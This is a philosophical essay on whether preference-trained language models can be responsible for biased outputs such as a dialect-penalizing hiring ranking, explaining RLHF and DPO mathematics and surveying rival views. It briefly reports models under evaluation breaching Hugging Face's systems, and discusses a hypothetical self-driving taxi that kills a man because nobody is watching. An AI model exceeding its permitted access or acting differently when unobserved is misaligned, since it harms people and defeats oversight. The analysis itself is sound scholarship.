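# Whether AI Systems Trained on Human Preferences Can Be Responsible for Biased Outputs

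## How preference training works, and what it means to be responsible

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Most models that the public uses also go through preference training, in which raters (called annotators or labelers in some papers) compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind of answer they favored. The raters' judgments can carry prejudice, and so can the text from which the model first learned. When such a model treats someone worse because of race, sex or religion, people disagree about who is responsible. Candidates include the model itself, its developer, the company that put it to use, the raters, and a society whose arrangements made the outcome likely. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as where in training the prejudice entered, and partly about what "responsible" means.

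In a hypothetical case, a logistics company pastes applications for warehouse jobs into a preference-trained language model and asks it to rank them by suitability. Two applicants have the same experience, the same forklift certificate and equally good references. One wrote her cover note in standard English. The other wrote hers in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak. The model ranks the second applicant low enough that she gets no interview. If she had written the same content in standard English, the two would have tied. The company's prompt did not mention dialect, the developer did not intend to penalize it, and the raters compared chatbot answers and never saw a job application.

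### From raw text to preferred answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. The resulting model is good at continuing a document but poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France, which a model at this stage might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A pretrained model also tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including biased ones, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). Although human feedback can itself introduce bias, Coyne describes it as the main technique for correcting this tendency.

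Before the comparison stage, developers usually train the model on sample questions with good answers so that it learns the format. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the standard method.

Next the developer collects preference data. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces also let the rater record how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, though developers often reduce this to "A beats B" before training. Lambert notes that the winning answer only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be bad. If both answers are condescending and the scale has no tie, the rater still has to pick one. The developer also decides whom to hire as raters, what instructions to give them, how to check their work and how to combine their judgments when they disagree. Coyne observes that technical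 reports often give only some of the reasons for these choices, or none.

Raters cannot read every answer a model will ever give. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how raters would judge that answer. The usual link between such numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

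$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ given that prompt is $p$, and the score of an answer is $r(x,y)$. The symbol $\ln$ stands for the natural logarithm, whose base $e$ is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is one half when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when $y_1$ leads by 1, and about 88 percent when it leads by 2. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for which rater made a choice, so the developer fits a single score to everyone's choices. Dialect can affect that score. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) cites earlier work that found dialect bias in reward models.

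In the last step the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Pursuing the score alone would go wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and hard enough optimization turns up answers that score well without being any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

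$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ is the language model in training, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The dot in $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for all possible answers. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, the outer one over those prompts and the inner one over answers the model writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the language model from before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and it is zero when the two models agree.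 The developer sets $\beta$, a positive number. The larger it is, the closer the model stays to the reference model and the less it can change to raise its score. "Max" means that training looks for the $\pi$ that makes the whole expression as large as possible.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

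Here $\pi^*$ is the best model by this standard, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Apart from that constant, an answer's final probability is its probability before this step multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. A prejudice could enter through either the earlier probability or the score.

A hypothetical example shows how much $\beta$ matters. Suppose two answers to a question have the same content, one in standard English and one in African American English. The starting model is equally likely to write either, and raters choose the standard one 60 times in 100. The fitted scores then differ by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. With $\beta$ at 1, the exact solution picks the standard version over the other 60 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it does so about 98 percent of the time. The raters' preference is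 the same in both runs, but the developer chose $\beta$. Real training only approximates the exact solution. The example also concerns how the model writes, whereas in the screening case it assessed someone else's writing. The model's learned preference for writing standard English would have to have affected its assessment of the applicant, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, drops the separate reward model. It works by reading the exact solution backwards. If the scores determine the best model, then the best model also reveals the scores:

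$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their scores. The resulting formula uses the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores, and the developer can fit it directly to the raters' choices. Both methods use the same preference data, but with this one an auditor no longer has a separate scorer to test for prejudice before it shapes the language model.

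The ratings can also come from AI models. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a language model judges which of two answers fits a given principle better. The rest of the training works the same way as with human ratings. Developers still use human ratings alongside AI ones, but the proportions for the latest models are not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic error, while AI judgments are consistent but have more systematic error. That may be true of error in general, but a prejudice that most of the human raters share would be a systematic error in their judgments.

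Leading models now go through many rounds of training, which mix preference data with other signals, such as rewards for mathematical answers that a program can check. This makes it harder to trace a particular behavior of the finished model to a single step than the sequence above suggests.

### What counts as a biased output

A biased output is one that treats or depicts people worse because of their social group, without good reason. Statisticians use "bias" more broadly, for any systematic error, with no moral judgment implied. In *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), the philosopher Catherine Stinson takes up Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's older distinction between that neutral sense and "bias of moral import". Friedman and Nissenbaum equate the moral kind with unfair discrimination, which is denying someone an opportunity or a good, or assigning them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or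 inappropriate grounds. The definition used here includes "depicts" to cover cases in which nobody loses a job or a loan, such as a story that casts every Arab character as a terrorist.

The screening case meets the definition. In the United States, dialect is a fairly good proxy for race, so a system that marks people down for their dialect also marks down the racial group associated with it. The clause about good reason also matters, because a newspaper hiring a proofreader could defend a preference for applicants who write standard English, while a warehouse could not. The definition does not mention intentions, so calling the ranking biased leaves open whether anyone is to blame for it.

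### What "responsible" can mean

Calling the model or the developer responsible for the ranking might mean any of several things. One is attributability, which means that the conduct expresses what an agent cares about or values, and so reflects on that agent. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) illustrates this with two people who step on your foot. Abegail does it because somebody pushed her into you, and Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but only Babila has shown herself to be cruel. Philosophers call this a difference in quality of will, meaning what people's conduct shows about their concern, or lack of it, for what matters morally. Blame of this kind consists of a negative moral judgment and disapproval, and does not require anger.

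An agent is answerable when others can properly ask for its reasons. A student with a low mark, for example, can ask the teacher why. The teacher might justify the mark by saying that the essay ignored the question, or excuse it by saying that the school office had handed out last year's marking guide. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a justification denies any fault, while an excuse admits the fault but resists the blame. They think a person can owe an answer even for a harm she took every reasonable precaution to prevent. The philosopher David Shoemaker ties answerability more closely to an agent's own judgment, and would say that such a person has nothing to answer for.

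Accountability involves resentment, sanctions and repair. If a neighbor borrows your bicycle and loses it by leaving it unlocked outside a shop, you can rightly resent his carelessness and expect him to replace it. Theories of accountability tend to treat blame as a response to a broken moral obligation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Responsibility*.

Legal liability is a duty to pay for harm, repair it or stop causing it, and courts may impose it on someone who is not morally at fault. If a delivery driver backs into a fence on her rounds, her employer will usually have to pay for the damage, even if it chose and trained her carefully.

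Forward-looking responsibility is a duty, held before anything has gone wrong, to prevent a harm or improve a state of affairs. It often comes with a role. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a driver must guard against collisions simply because she is the driver.

An agent can be responsible in one of these ways without the others. Altehenger and colleagues note that one can judge a person cruel and still doubt that she deserves punishment. The employer who pays for the fence has done nothing cruel or even careless. Some philosophers accept fewer kinds of responsibility. Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert argue that attributability is the only kind of moral responsibility, while Neil Levy has questioned whether attributability is a genuine form of responsibility at all. The kind of responsibility matters in the screening case. A language model has no money to compensate the applicant,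 so suing it would make little sense, but that alone does not rule out its ranking expressing something like an attitude. The developer might owe the applicant an explanation even though nobody on its staff bore her any ill will.

### Where a bias sits and who is responsible for it

In June 2020 a program that sharpens blurred photographs turned a recognizable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. Others replied that this excused the designers of algorithms too easily. Stinson argues that sorting such cases into biased data, biased people and biased algorithms confuses the question of where in the system the bias is with the question of who, if anyone, is morally or legally responsible for it.

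Stinson illustrates the gap between bias and responsibility with school boards in the Toronto area, which in 2020 assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The bias clearly came from officials applying a harmless-looking sorting rule to a scarce good, but responsibility for it is much less clear. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, and Stinson thinks this case may fall in a grey area. Conversely, programmers' pure intentions are no evidence that a model is free of bias.

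If investigators traced the warehouse ranking to the preference data, they would know where the bias is, but responsibility would still depend on how it got there. If the developer's written instructions told raters to reward "professional" wording, whoever wrote the instructions looks more responsible than the raters who followed them. Without such an instruction, each rater might have leaned slightly against the dialect without noticing. Or the developer might have seen the bias in its own tests and released the model anyway, which would be reckless because it knowingly created an unreasonable risk. If the investigators had traced the ranking to the pretraining text, they could hardly blame the millions of strangers who wrote it for a warehouse's hiring decision. The logistics company would be a better candidate, because it chose to rank people with a tool it had never tested on different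 dialects.

Where the bias came from still matters as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes a principle from Carolina Sartorio on which an agent who is responsible for an act is also responsible for what the act causes, provided, roughly, that the agent foresaw the likely consequences or was able and obliged to foresee them. Finding the bias in the preference data helps establish the causal part of that test, but does not show what anyone knew or should have known.

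There are four main views of such cases, and some could be true together because their defenders don't all mean the same thing by responsibility. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model cannot be morally responsible for anything because it has no commitments of its own, and that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems, existing or soon to exist, can themselves be blameworthy in the attributability sense, because their behavior can show a lack of good will. On the third view, developers are responsible whatever the raters preferred. Similarly, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that the organization that builds the application should explain whose preferences count, and for how much. The fourth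 view draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing wrong.

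## The view that the system only reproduces bias and cannot be responsible

Someone can accept that the warehouse ranking was biased and kept an applicant from getting an interview, and still deny that the model is responsible. A bathroom scale may add two kilos to everyone's weight, but nobody blames the scale. On this view, a language model passes on patterns, including prejudiced ones, from its training text and raters without holding any of them as its own.

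### The argument from commitment

Keshet argues that language models built on the transformer, the design behind most of them, are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. On Keshet's account, moral responsibility requires a kind of agency that bears commitments, and this agency amounts to the free will that matters for responsibility. It requires both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, and transformer-based models have neither.

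"Agency" has a strict sense here. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use the word more broadly, for a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and think that AI developers increasingly use systems with some degree of it. Keshet could agree and still deny that such systems commit themselves to anything.

To support the first premise, he contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with one who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed himself to a course of action, however bad, and others can ask him to justify or disown it. The seizure expresses no commitment. This focus on commitment suits answerability and accountability better than attributability. A man who talks over every woman in a meeting may never have committed himself to anything, yet his colleagues may think his behavior reflects badly on him. Defenders of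 the quality-of-will account would agree.

The second premise depends on intentionality, which is the property of being about something. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature of the room, but only because people read it that way. If it shows the wrong temperature, it has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. Keshet calls the thermometer's intentionality derived and the person's intrinsic, because the thought means something to the person who has it. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality. Someone who promises to return a book has to understand what she promised in order to recognize later whether she kept her word. She also has to regard the promise as hers, which is roughly what Keshet means by self-attributed action.

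The conclusion would follow without the third premise, but the premise answers the objection that variation in a model's output is a kind of choice. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one, often at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different rankings on different runs. Keshet answers that free will depends on authorship, and that randomness adds only unpredictability. If a second run had ranked the applicant third, it would not have been because anyone had changed their mind about her.

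To support the fourth premise, he argues that models learn which words tend to go together, and he sees no way for this to produce meanings that exist for the system itself. He adds that models have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown an output. He extends the argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because they generate those steps in the same way as any other text.

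In an appendix, Keshet takes up four objections. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so helps to predict it. Keshet replies that being able to predict a system this way does not show that anything is meaningful to it. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, so a machine with the right organization would have beliefs. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not establish meaning or ownership. This reply is weak, since functionalists also care about causal roles inside the system, and many would say that a state means something to a system simply by playing such a role. Compatibilists think free will needs only the right sort of causes, typically ones that respond to reasons. Keshet accepts that standard but denies that models meet it, because statistical correlations govern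 what they do.

The remaining objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes models as answering from several, possibly incompatible moral perspectives instead of a single stable one. The paper distinguishes moral competence, the ability to identify and evaluate moral considerations, from moral agency, which involves acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility.

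Inconsistency alone doesn't show that a system can't be responsible, since we blame people more when they preach honesty and then lie. Keshet's argument must therefore rest on the claim that the system can't reconcile its contradictions. A current model will often withdraw one of two contradictory statements when a user points them out, but Keshet would presumably count that as more text generation. In that case no output could count as evidence against his view, and his argument depends on what he says about the mechanism and the training.

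### What preference training changes

His description of training fits pretraining only. In that stage the developer adjusts the model to make existing text as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text from the training data, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that token based on the tokens before it. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding text in the data rather than its own output, a practice called teacher forcing. Keshet infers that sampling plays no part in training and that the objective captures only regularities in how people use language.

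Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of preference training that uses a separate reward model, works differently because the model being trained learns from answers it has generated itself. If it writes four answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0, a typical algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which supplies the right outputs in advance, are not. His reason is that reinforcement learning responds to the effects of outputs, and so produces systems that exploit how their outputs change what they encounter next. Preference training fits that description only loosely, because it commonly scores one answer at a time. This gives the model little chance to learn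 how its answer affects a conversation, let alone a job applicant. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, warns against inferring agency from the name of the algorithm. He considers it an empirical question whether this training makes a model more agentic.

Sampling is a poor basis for attributing responsibility. Direct preference optimization can train a model entirely on stored comparisons, with no new answers from the model, and in the ideal case it produces the same final model as training that uses sampling. It would be odd if only one of two identical models could be responsible for a biased ranking because it had been trained on its own answers.

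Reinforcement learning might strengthen the case against responsibility. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada considers an agent whose designer rewards it for reaching cheese and not for reaching grapes. The agent may reach grapes by accident or through ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors, it will always choose cheese. It cannot learn to have a different reward, because the reward is the standard by which it learns. An agent with a bad reward function is similarly unable to choose good actions knowingly and competently, so Sripada concludes that it is not truly responsible for the bad ones. Randomness would only make the agent less predictable. Rewarding it for doing whatever morality requires would not help either, since the designer could just as well have rewarded selfishness.

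On this reasoning, nobody could blame a model for favoring standard English if its reward model gave standard English higher scores. But Sripada treats the reward function as the agent's aims, and TurnTrout objects to the word "reward" because it suggests that the trained system will seek the rewarding quantity. Training scores may give a language model habits without making it pursue high scores. The argument may also apply to people. Sripada finds it plausible that human beings have the same architecture, though that is an open empirical question. If they do, the argument implies that no one is truly responsible, and Keshet could not leave responsibility with designers and users.

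Preference training is a bigger problem for his argument about meaning. He relies on Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese only from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned of it through a chain of testimony. Training text puts a language model at the end of similar chains. They propose that certain models, particularly preference-trained ones, have the causal and historical relations to the world that intrinsic meaning requires.

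Coelho Mollo and Millière use "intrinsic" in a weaker sense than Keshet does. For them, a state has intrinsic meaning if its meaning does not depend on an outside interpreter, whereas Keshet also requires that the state be meaningful for the system. They take no position on whether models understand anything, and they doubt that grounded states are enough for agency. Their argument therefore rebuts the claim that a model trained on text can only relate words to other words, but it does not show that Keshet's further requirement is unnecessary.

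The scoring procedure does not itself give a model the capacity to own its acts, because it can make an answer more likely whether or not the model treats that answer as its own. A model might still acquire something like that capacity during training. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews research in which models fine-tuned toward a behavior could describe it when asked, and in which models showed a limited and highly unreliable form of introspection. These results count against Keshet's claim that a model's outputs involve no self-reference, although describing a habit is not the same as endorsing it. The correction about sampling does not refute Keshet's conclusion, but the conclusion now depends on a claim about ownership and inner meaning that his account of training does not establish.

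### Whether the mechanism rules out a mind

Keshet often infers what a model lacks from how it works, arguing that it does not respond to reasons because correlations govern its behavior. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a mechanical explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if the two compete and the mechanical one is better. Often the two don't compete. A neuroscientist's account of a manager's decision would not show that she had no reasons for it. Likewise, a model that predicts the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also doing a logic exercise. The description "it predicts the next token" fits every possible output, so it is little help in predicting what a model will do in a new case. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*,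 similarly object to calling models "just" next-token predictors without specifying which critical capacity the models lack.

Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models produce text without representing the reader's state of mind. Grzankowski and colleagues find it particularly plausible that models learn to represent human minds during preference training, because the reward model that scores them estimates human preferences. They also caution against inferring too much from models' failures. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words as multi-letter tokens, which is closer to poor eyesight than to an inability to count. Similarly, a model could give conflicting answers about promises for some reason other than a total lack of moral judgment.

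Their own modest position allows talk of a model's beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, such as an internal state with a certain content and certain effects. They list moral agency, along with consciousness, among the phenomena that may demand considerably more. One could therefore say that the screening model believed the second applicant to be less suitable without holding it responsible for anything. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* is more pessimistic about the evidence, and holds that identifying mental states in AI systems is prohibitively difficult and likely to remain so. If so, it would be hard to establish that a model has commitments, and equally hard to confirm that it has none.

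### The argument from consciousness

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues against AI responsibility on grounds that do not depend on how a model is trained. Philosophers of mind imagine zombies, creatures physically identical to us that behave as we do but have no experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray friends and apologize without feeling anything. Véliz argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms, which already select job candidates, behave like it in some ways.

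Véliz argues that acting for moral reasons requires valuing things, and that valuing requires feeling. If a system feels nothing, its "values" are at most items on a list with numerical weights. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason when it moves away. She thinks that understanding what it means to harm someone, and caring about it, both require some experience of pleasure and pain. It need not be the same pain, since a person who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor.

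Users of current language models do something that looks a lot like persuasion, so Véliz's 2021 claim that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, has dated. The logistics company, for example, could tell the model that dialect has no bearing on driving a forklift, and the ranking might change. Véliz could answer that this is one more instruction to a system that feels nothing, as she says of a robot that offers to carry someone's groceries. Her argument would then depend on the claim that the system feels nothing.

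In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) challenges that claim by asking whether each of four capacities that moral agency seems to require needs felt experience. The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything. Moral concepts seem harder to have without felt experience because the concept of pain has a first-person side, but we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when someone else is hurt. An agent with only the third-person concept could still know that people want pain to stop and that causing it is bad, and Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

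Responding to moral reasons involves noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an act, and being able to change course because of it. Semler describes a man whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. The man must notice this, count it against taking that route, and be able to choose differently as a result. Feelings help people do this, but people also decide without them, and sometimes against them.

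Semler and Véliz disagree most sharply over moral understanding. Semler takes this to include being able to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one in one's own words, and apply it to a similar case. Understanding also often goes beyond experience, since we can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz can accept this example because she requires only some feeling, not the same feeling as the octopus. Semler concedes that the people in such examples are all conscious and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the argument is partly speculative. Semler more cautiously concludes that those who require feeling must explain why a minimum of it should make the difference. Philosophers who consider emotions part of responsibility itself will think they can already explain this.

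None of this makes current models moral agents. Semler says that simple chatbots do not qualify, and does not claim that existing AI systems possess concepts. Still, someone who wants to excuse the screening model would have to show which capacity it lacks. If the model kept marking down the dialect after the company explained why dialect was irrelevant, that would suggest that it could not adjust to moral reasons, at least in this case. But a prejudiced manager might do the same, and we would not conclude that he lacked the capacity altogether.

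### Standing in a human practice

Fenoglio sets inner capacities aside and draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may challenge. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments and whether they are entitled to them. When a person and a language model exchange text, only the person keeps score. People judge whether the output is correct and answer for acting on it, and the output has no standing until somebody takes it up. Preference training turns some human assessments into a training signal but does not make the model an assessor. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle also use anthropological and sociological arguments to contest the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system.

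Fenoglio argues that more capable models still could not be responsible, because they would lack a position among parties who can challenge and sanction one another. He applies this to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People had set the objective and configured the permissions, and human institutions answered for the breach.

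This means that better models would not count against the view, but it makes responsibility depend heavily on whom a community chooses to recognize. Slaveholding societies denied enslaved people many kinds of standing, yet, as Véliz notes, enslaved people can be morally responsible. The natural explanation is that they had the relevant capacities. Fenoglio himself moves back toward a capacity-based view when he says that a preference-trained model has not internalized the raters' reasons because there is "nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". Research on the model's inner workings could count against that claim. He also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a standing that they now lack.

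### Who answers for the ranking

In the screening case, the view allows every criticism of the ranking itself. Keshet accepts that people can assess any system's outputs against a standard, including a moral one, without treating the system as their author. The ranking was unfair, the company should not have relied on it, and the developer may have to retrain the model. But on this view, the applicant would be mistaken to resent the model or demand that it justify itself. If it replied that her cover note seemed unprofessional, the reply might help an investigator find the fault, but it would not be an answer in the sense that a hiring manager's reply would be.

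Responsibility then falls on people and institutions. Véliz names those who design, program, commission, implement and audit algorithms. For the warehouse, that could include the developer's staff who decided what to test for, the manager who bought the tool and anyone whose job was to check it. Fenoglio's emphasis on uptake also points to whoever acted on the ranking. If a recruiter read the list and phoned only the top ten, she gave it its authority. If software sent the rejections automatically, whoever arranged that had accepted the rankings in advance. The raters' responsibility is harder to judge, since they helped shape the model but had no say in how anyone used it.

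Véliz worries that treating the algorithm as an agent would excuse these people and encourage recklessness. That is a good reason to be careful about whom companies and courts blame. It is weaker evidence that the model is not an agent, because blaming one party need not reduce another's blame. Two burglars, for example, can both be fully to blame for one burglary. And even if the model is not responsible, it does not follow that any person meets the conditions for responsibility. The developer might have tested for bias based on names and had no reason to consider dialect, and the recruiter might have had good reason to trust the tests. In that case there would be a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody is.

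## The view that the system itself can be blameworthy

If the warehouse ranking reflected badly on the model itself, the model would be responsible for it after all, at least in the sense called attributability. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can be responsible in this sense. They do not claim that a system could deserve punishment or owe anyone an explanation, and their view allows people to blame its designers and users as well. They also distinguish being blameworthy from being useful to blame. Altehenger and Menges (2024) think that blaming AI can serve many of the purposes of blaming people, but a useful response can still be unfitting, just as it can be useful to laugh at a joke that isn't funny.

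### Travis and Tesber

The argument starts with two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit when he drives. He has learned that driving fast makes him more money and that obeying traffic rules usually does too, though breaking them can be more profitable when nobody is watching. One night he sees a man lying in a long, narrow lane. He can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody would find out, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi in the same lane with the same goal. It detects the man, registers that nobody is watching, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximize profit, and does it.

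Travis is indifferent to the man rather than hostile, and that seems enough to call Travis ruthless. Anyone who blames Travis but excuses Tesber has to find a relevant difference between them. The obvious one is that Travis is literally indifferent to morality, while a car is indifferent only figuratively, as the sea is. Altehenger and colleagues try to remove this difference by explaining what caring about something involves.

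They take their account from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which holds that to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, for its own sake and not as a means to something else. On this account, an agent is blameworthy for an act if either of two things explains it:

- an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad
- the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good

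The explanation must also rationalize the act, which roughly means showing how the act made sense given what the agent wanted. The desire for the right can be "complete" or "partial". If utilitarianism were the correct moral theory, the complete desire would be to maximize happiness. A partial desire is for something there is some moral reason to do, such as relieving suffering, telling the truth, distributing goods equally or not killing people. In either case, the agent must want the thing under the right concept. Someone who only wants to do what his late father would have approved of does not intrinsically desire honesty, even if his father approved only of honest acts.

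A drone whose only desire in combat was to kill people, whether or not they were legitimate targets, would meet the first condition and show ill will. Tesber meets the second. The account also allows for praise, because a healthcare robot that acted on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will.

Other quality-of-will theories explain caring through emotions or through judgments about what is right. Altehenger and colleagues leave these theories aside because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions or make such judgments. They add that if some systems did, these theories would also imply that AI can be blameworthy.

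### Four theories of desire

The argument only works if Tesber literally has desires. On the most common theory, a desire is a disposition. In a simple version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do whatever it represents as profitable. A critic could say that Tesber's representations are not beliefs because, unlike human beliefs, they don't affect what it says. Altehenger and colleagues answer that, by this standard, infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia would have no beliefs either. The objection is even weaker for a language model, because its representations do affect what it says.

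According to a related theory, a desire is an internal state whose function is to cause certain behavior, as a heart's function is to pump blood. Evolution and learning give animals' states their functions, and deliberate design could do the same for machines. If design could not, an android that processed information exactly as a human does would have no desires, which Altehenger and colleagues find unacceptable.

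On the phenomenological theory, to desire something is to be disposed to have certain feelings about it, such as pleasure when one comes to believe it has happened. Here they claim only that nobody can rule out that a realistic AI system has such feelings, because nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

The reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder hold, defines an intrinsic desire by what triggers learning. In the example, Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Because of the way his brain works, representing her smile directly raises the chance of a positive learning signal, provided the smile was at least partly unexpected. The signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own, so he is more likely to respond that way next time. According to the reward theory,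 this link between representing smiles and positive learning signals is his desire for people to smile at him. In general, an agent intrinsically desires something to be the case if representing it as the case makes the agent's reward system more likely to produce a positive learning signal.

Some machines have reward systems. Altehenger and colleagues describe a computer game agent designed to maximize a human player's enjoyment. When the player gives positive feedback on an action, the agent becomes more likely to act that way in similar situations. The reward theory implies that this agent intrinsically desires positive feedback. If Tesber learned from a signal triggered when it represented that it had maximized profit, it would intrinsically desire profit.

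### Applying the reward theory to preference training

Altehenger and colleagues do not discuss language models. Their game agent seems much like a language model trained on human preferences, but extending the argument is harder than that similarity suggests. When the reward model scores an answer, the training algorithm typically compares the score with a baseline, such as the average for that prompt. An answer that scores as expected therefore changes the model little, just as a smile Louis fully expected would teach him little.

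The problem is that whatever represents the answer as good, and so triggers the learning signal, is in the reward model, which is usually a separate program. The language model can learn from the score without representing its answer as one that people would approve of. One could treat the language model, the reward model and the training algorithm as a single learner, since the parts of Louis's brain that produce learning signals are also different from the parts that move his feet. That larger system might desire high-scoring answers, but the logistics company has only the language model. Direct preference optimization doesn't use a separate reward model at all.

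The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are also usually fixed before anyone uses it. If a surgeon disabled Louis's reward system the night before the dance, Louis might still step back out of habit when Ella stepped forward, but on the reward theory he would no longer want her to smile. The screening model seems to be in the same position. If the developer collected recruiters' ratings of its rankings and trained on them, learning would resume, but in a later version of the model. A defender might reply that models also adapt within a conversation, for instance by writing a shorter list after a complaint about a long one. It is unclear whether this involves the right kind of learning signal, since the weights don't change.

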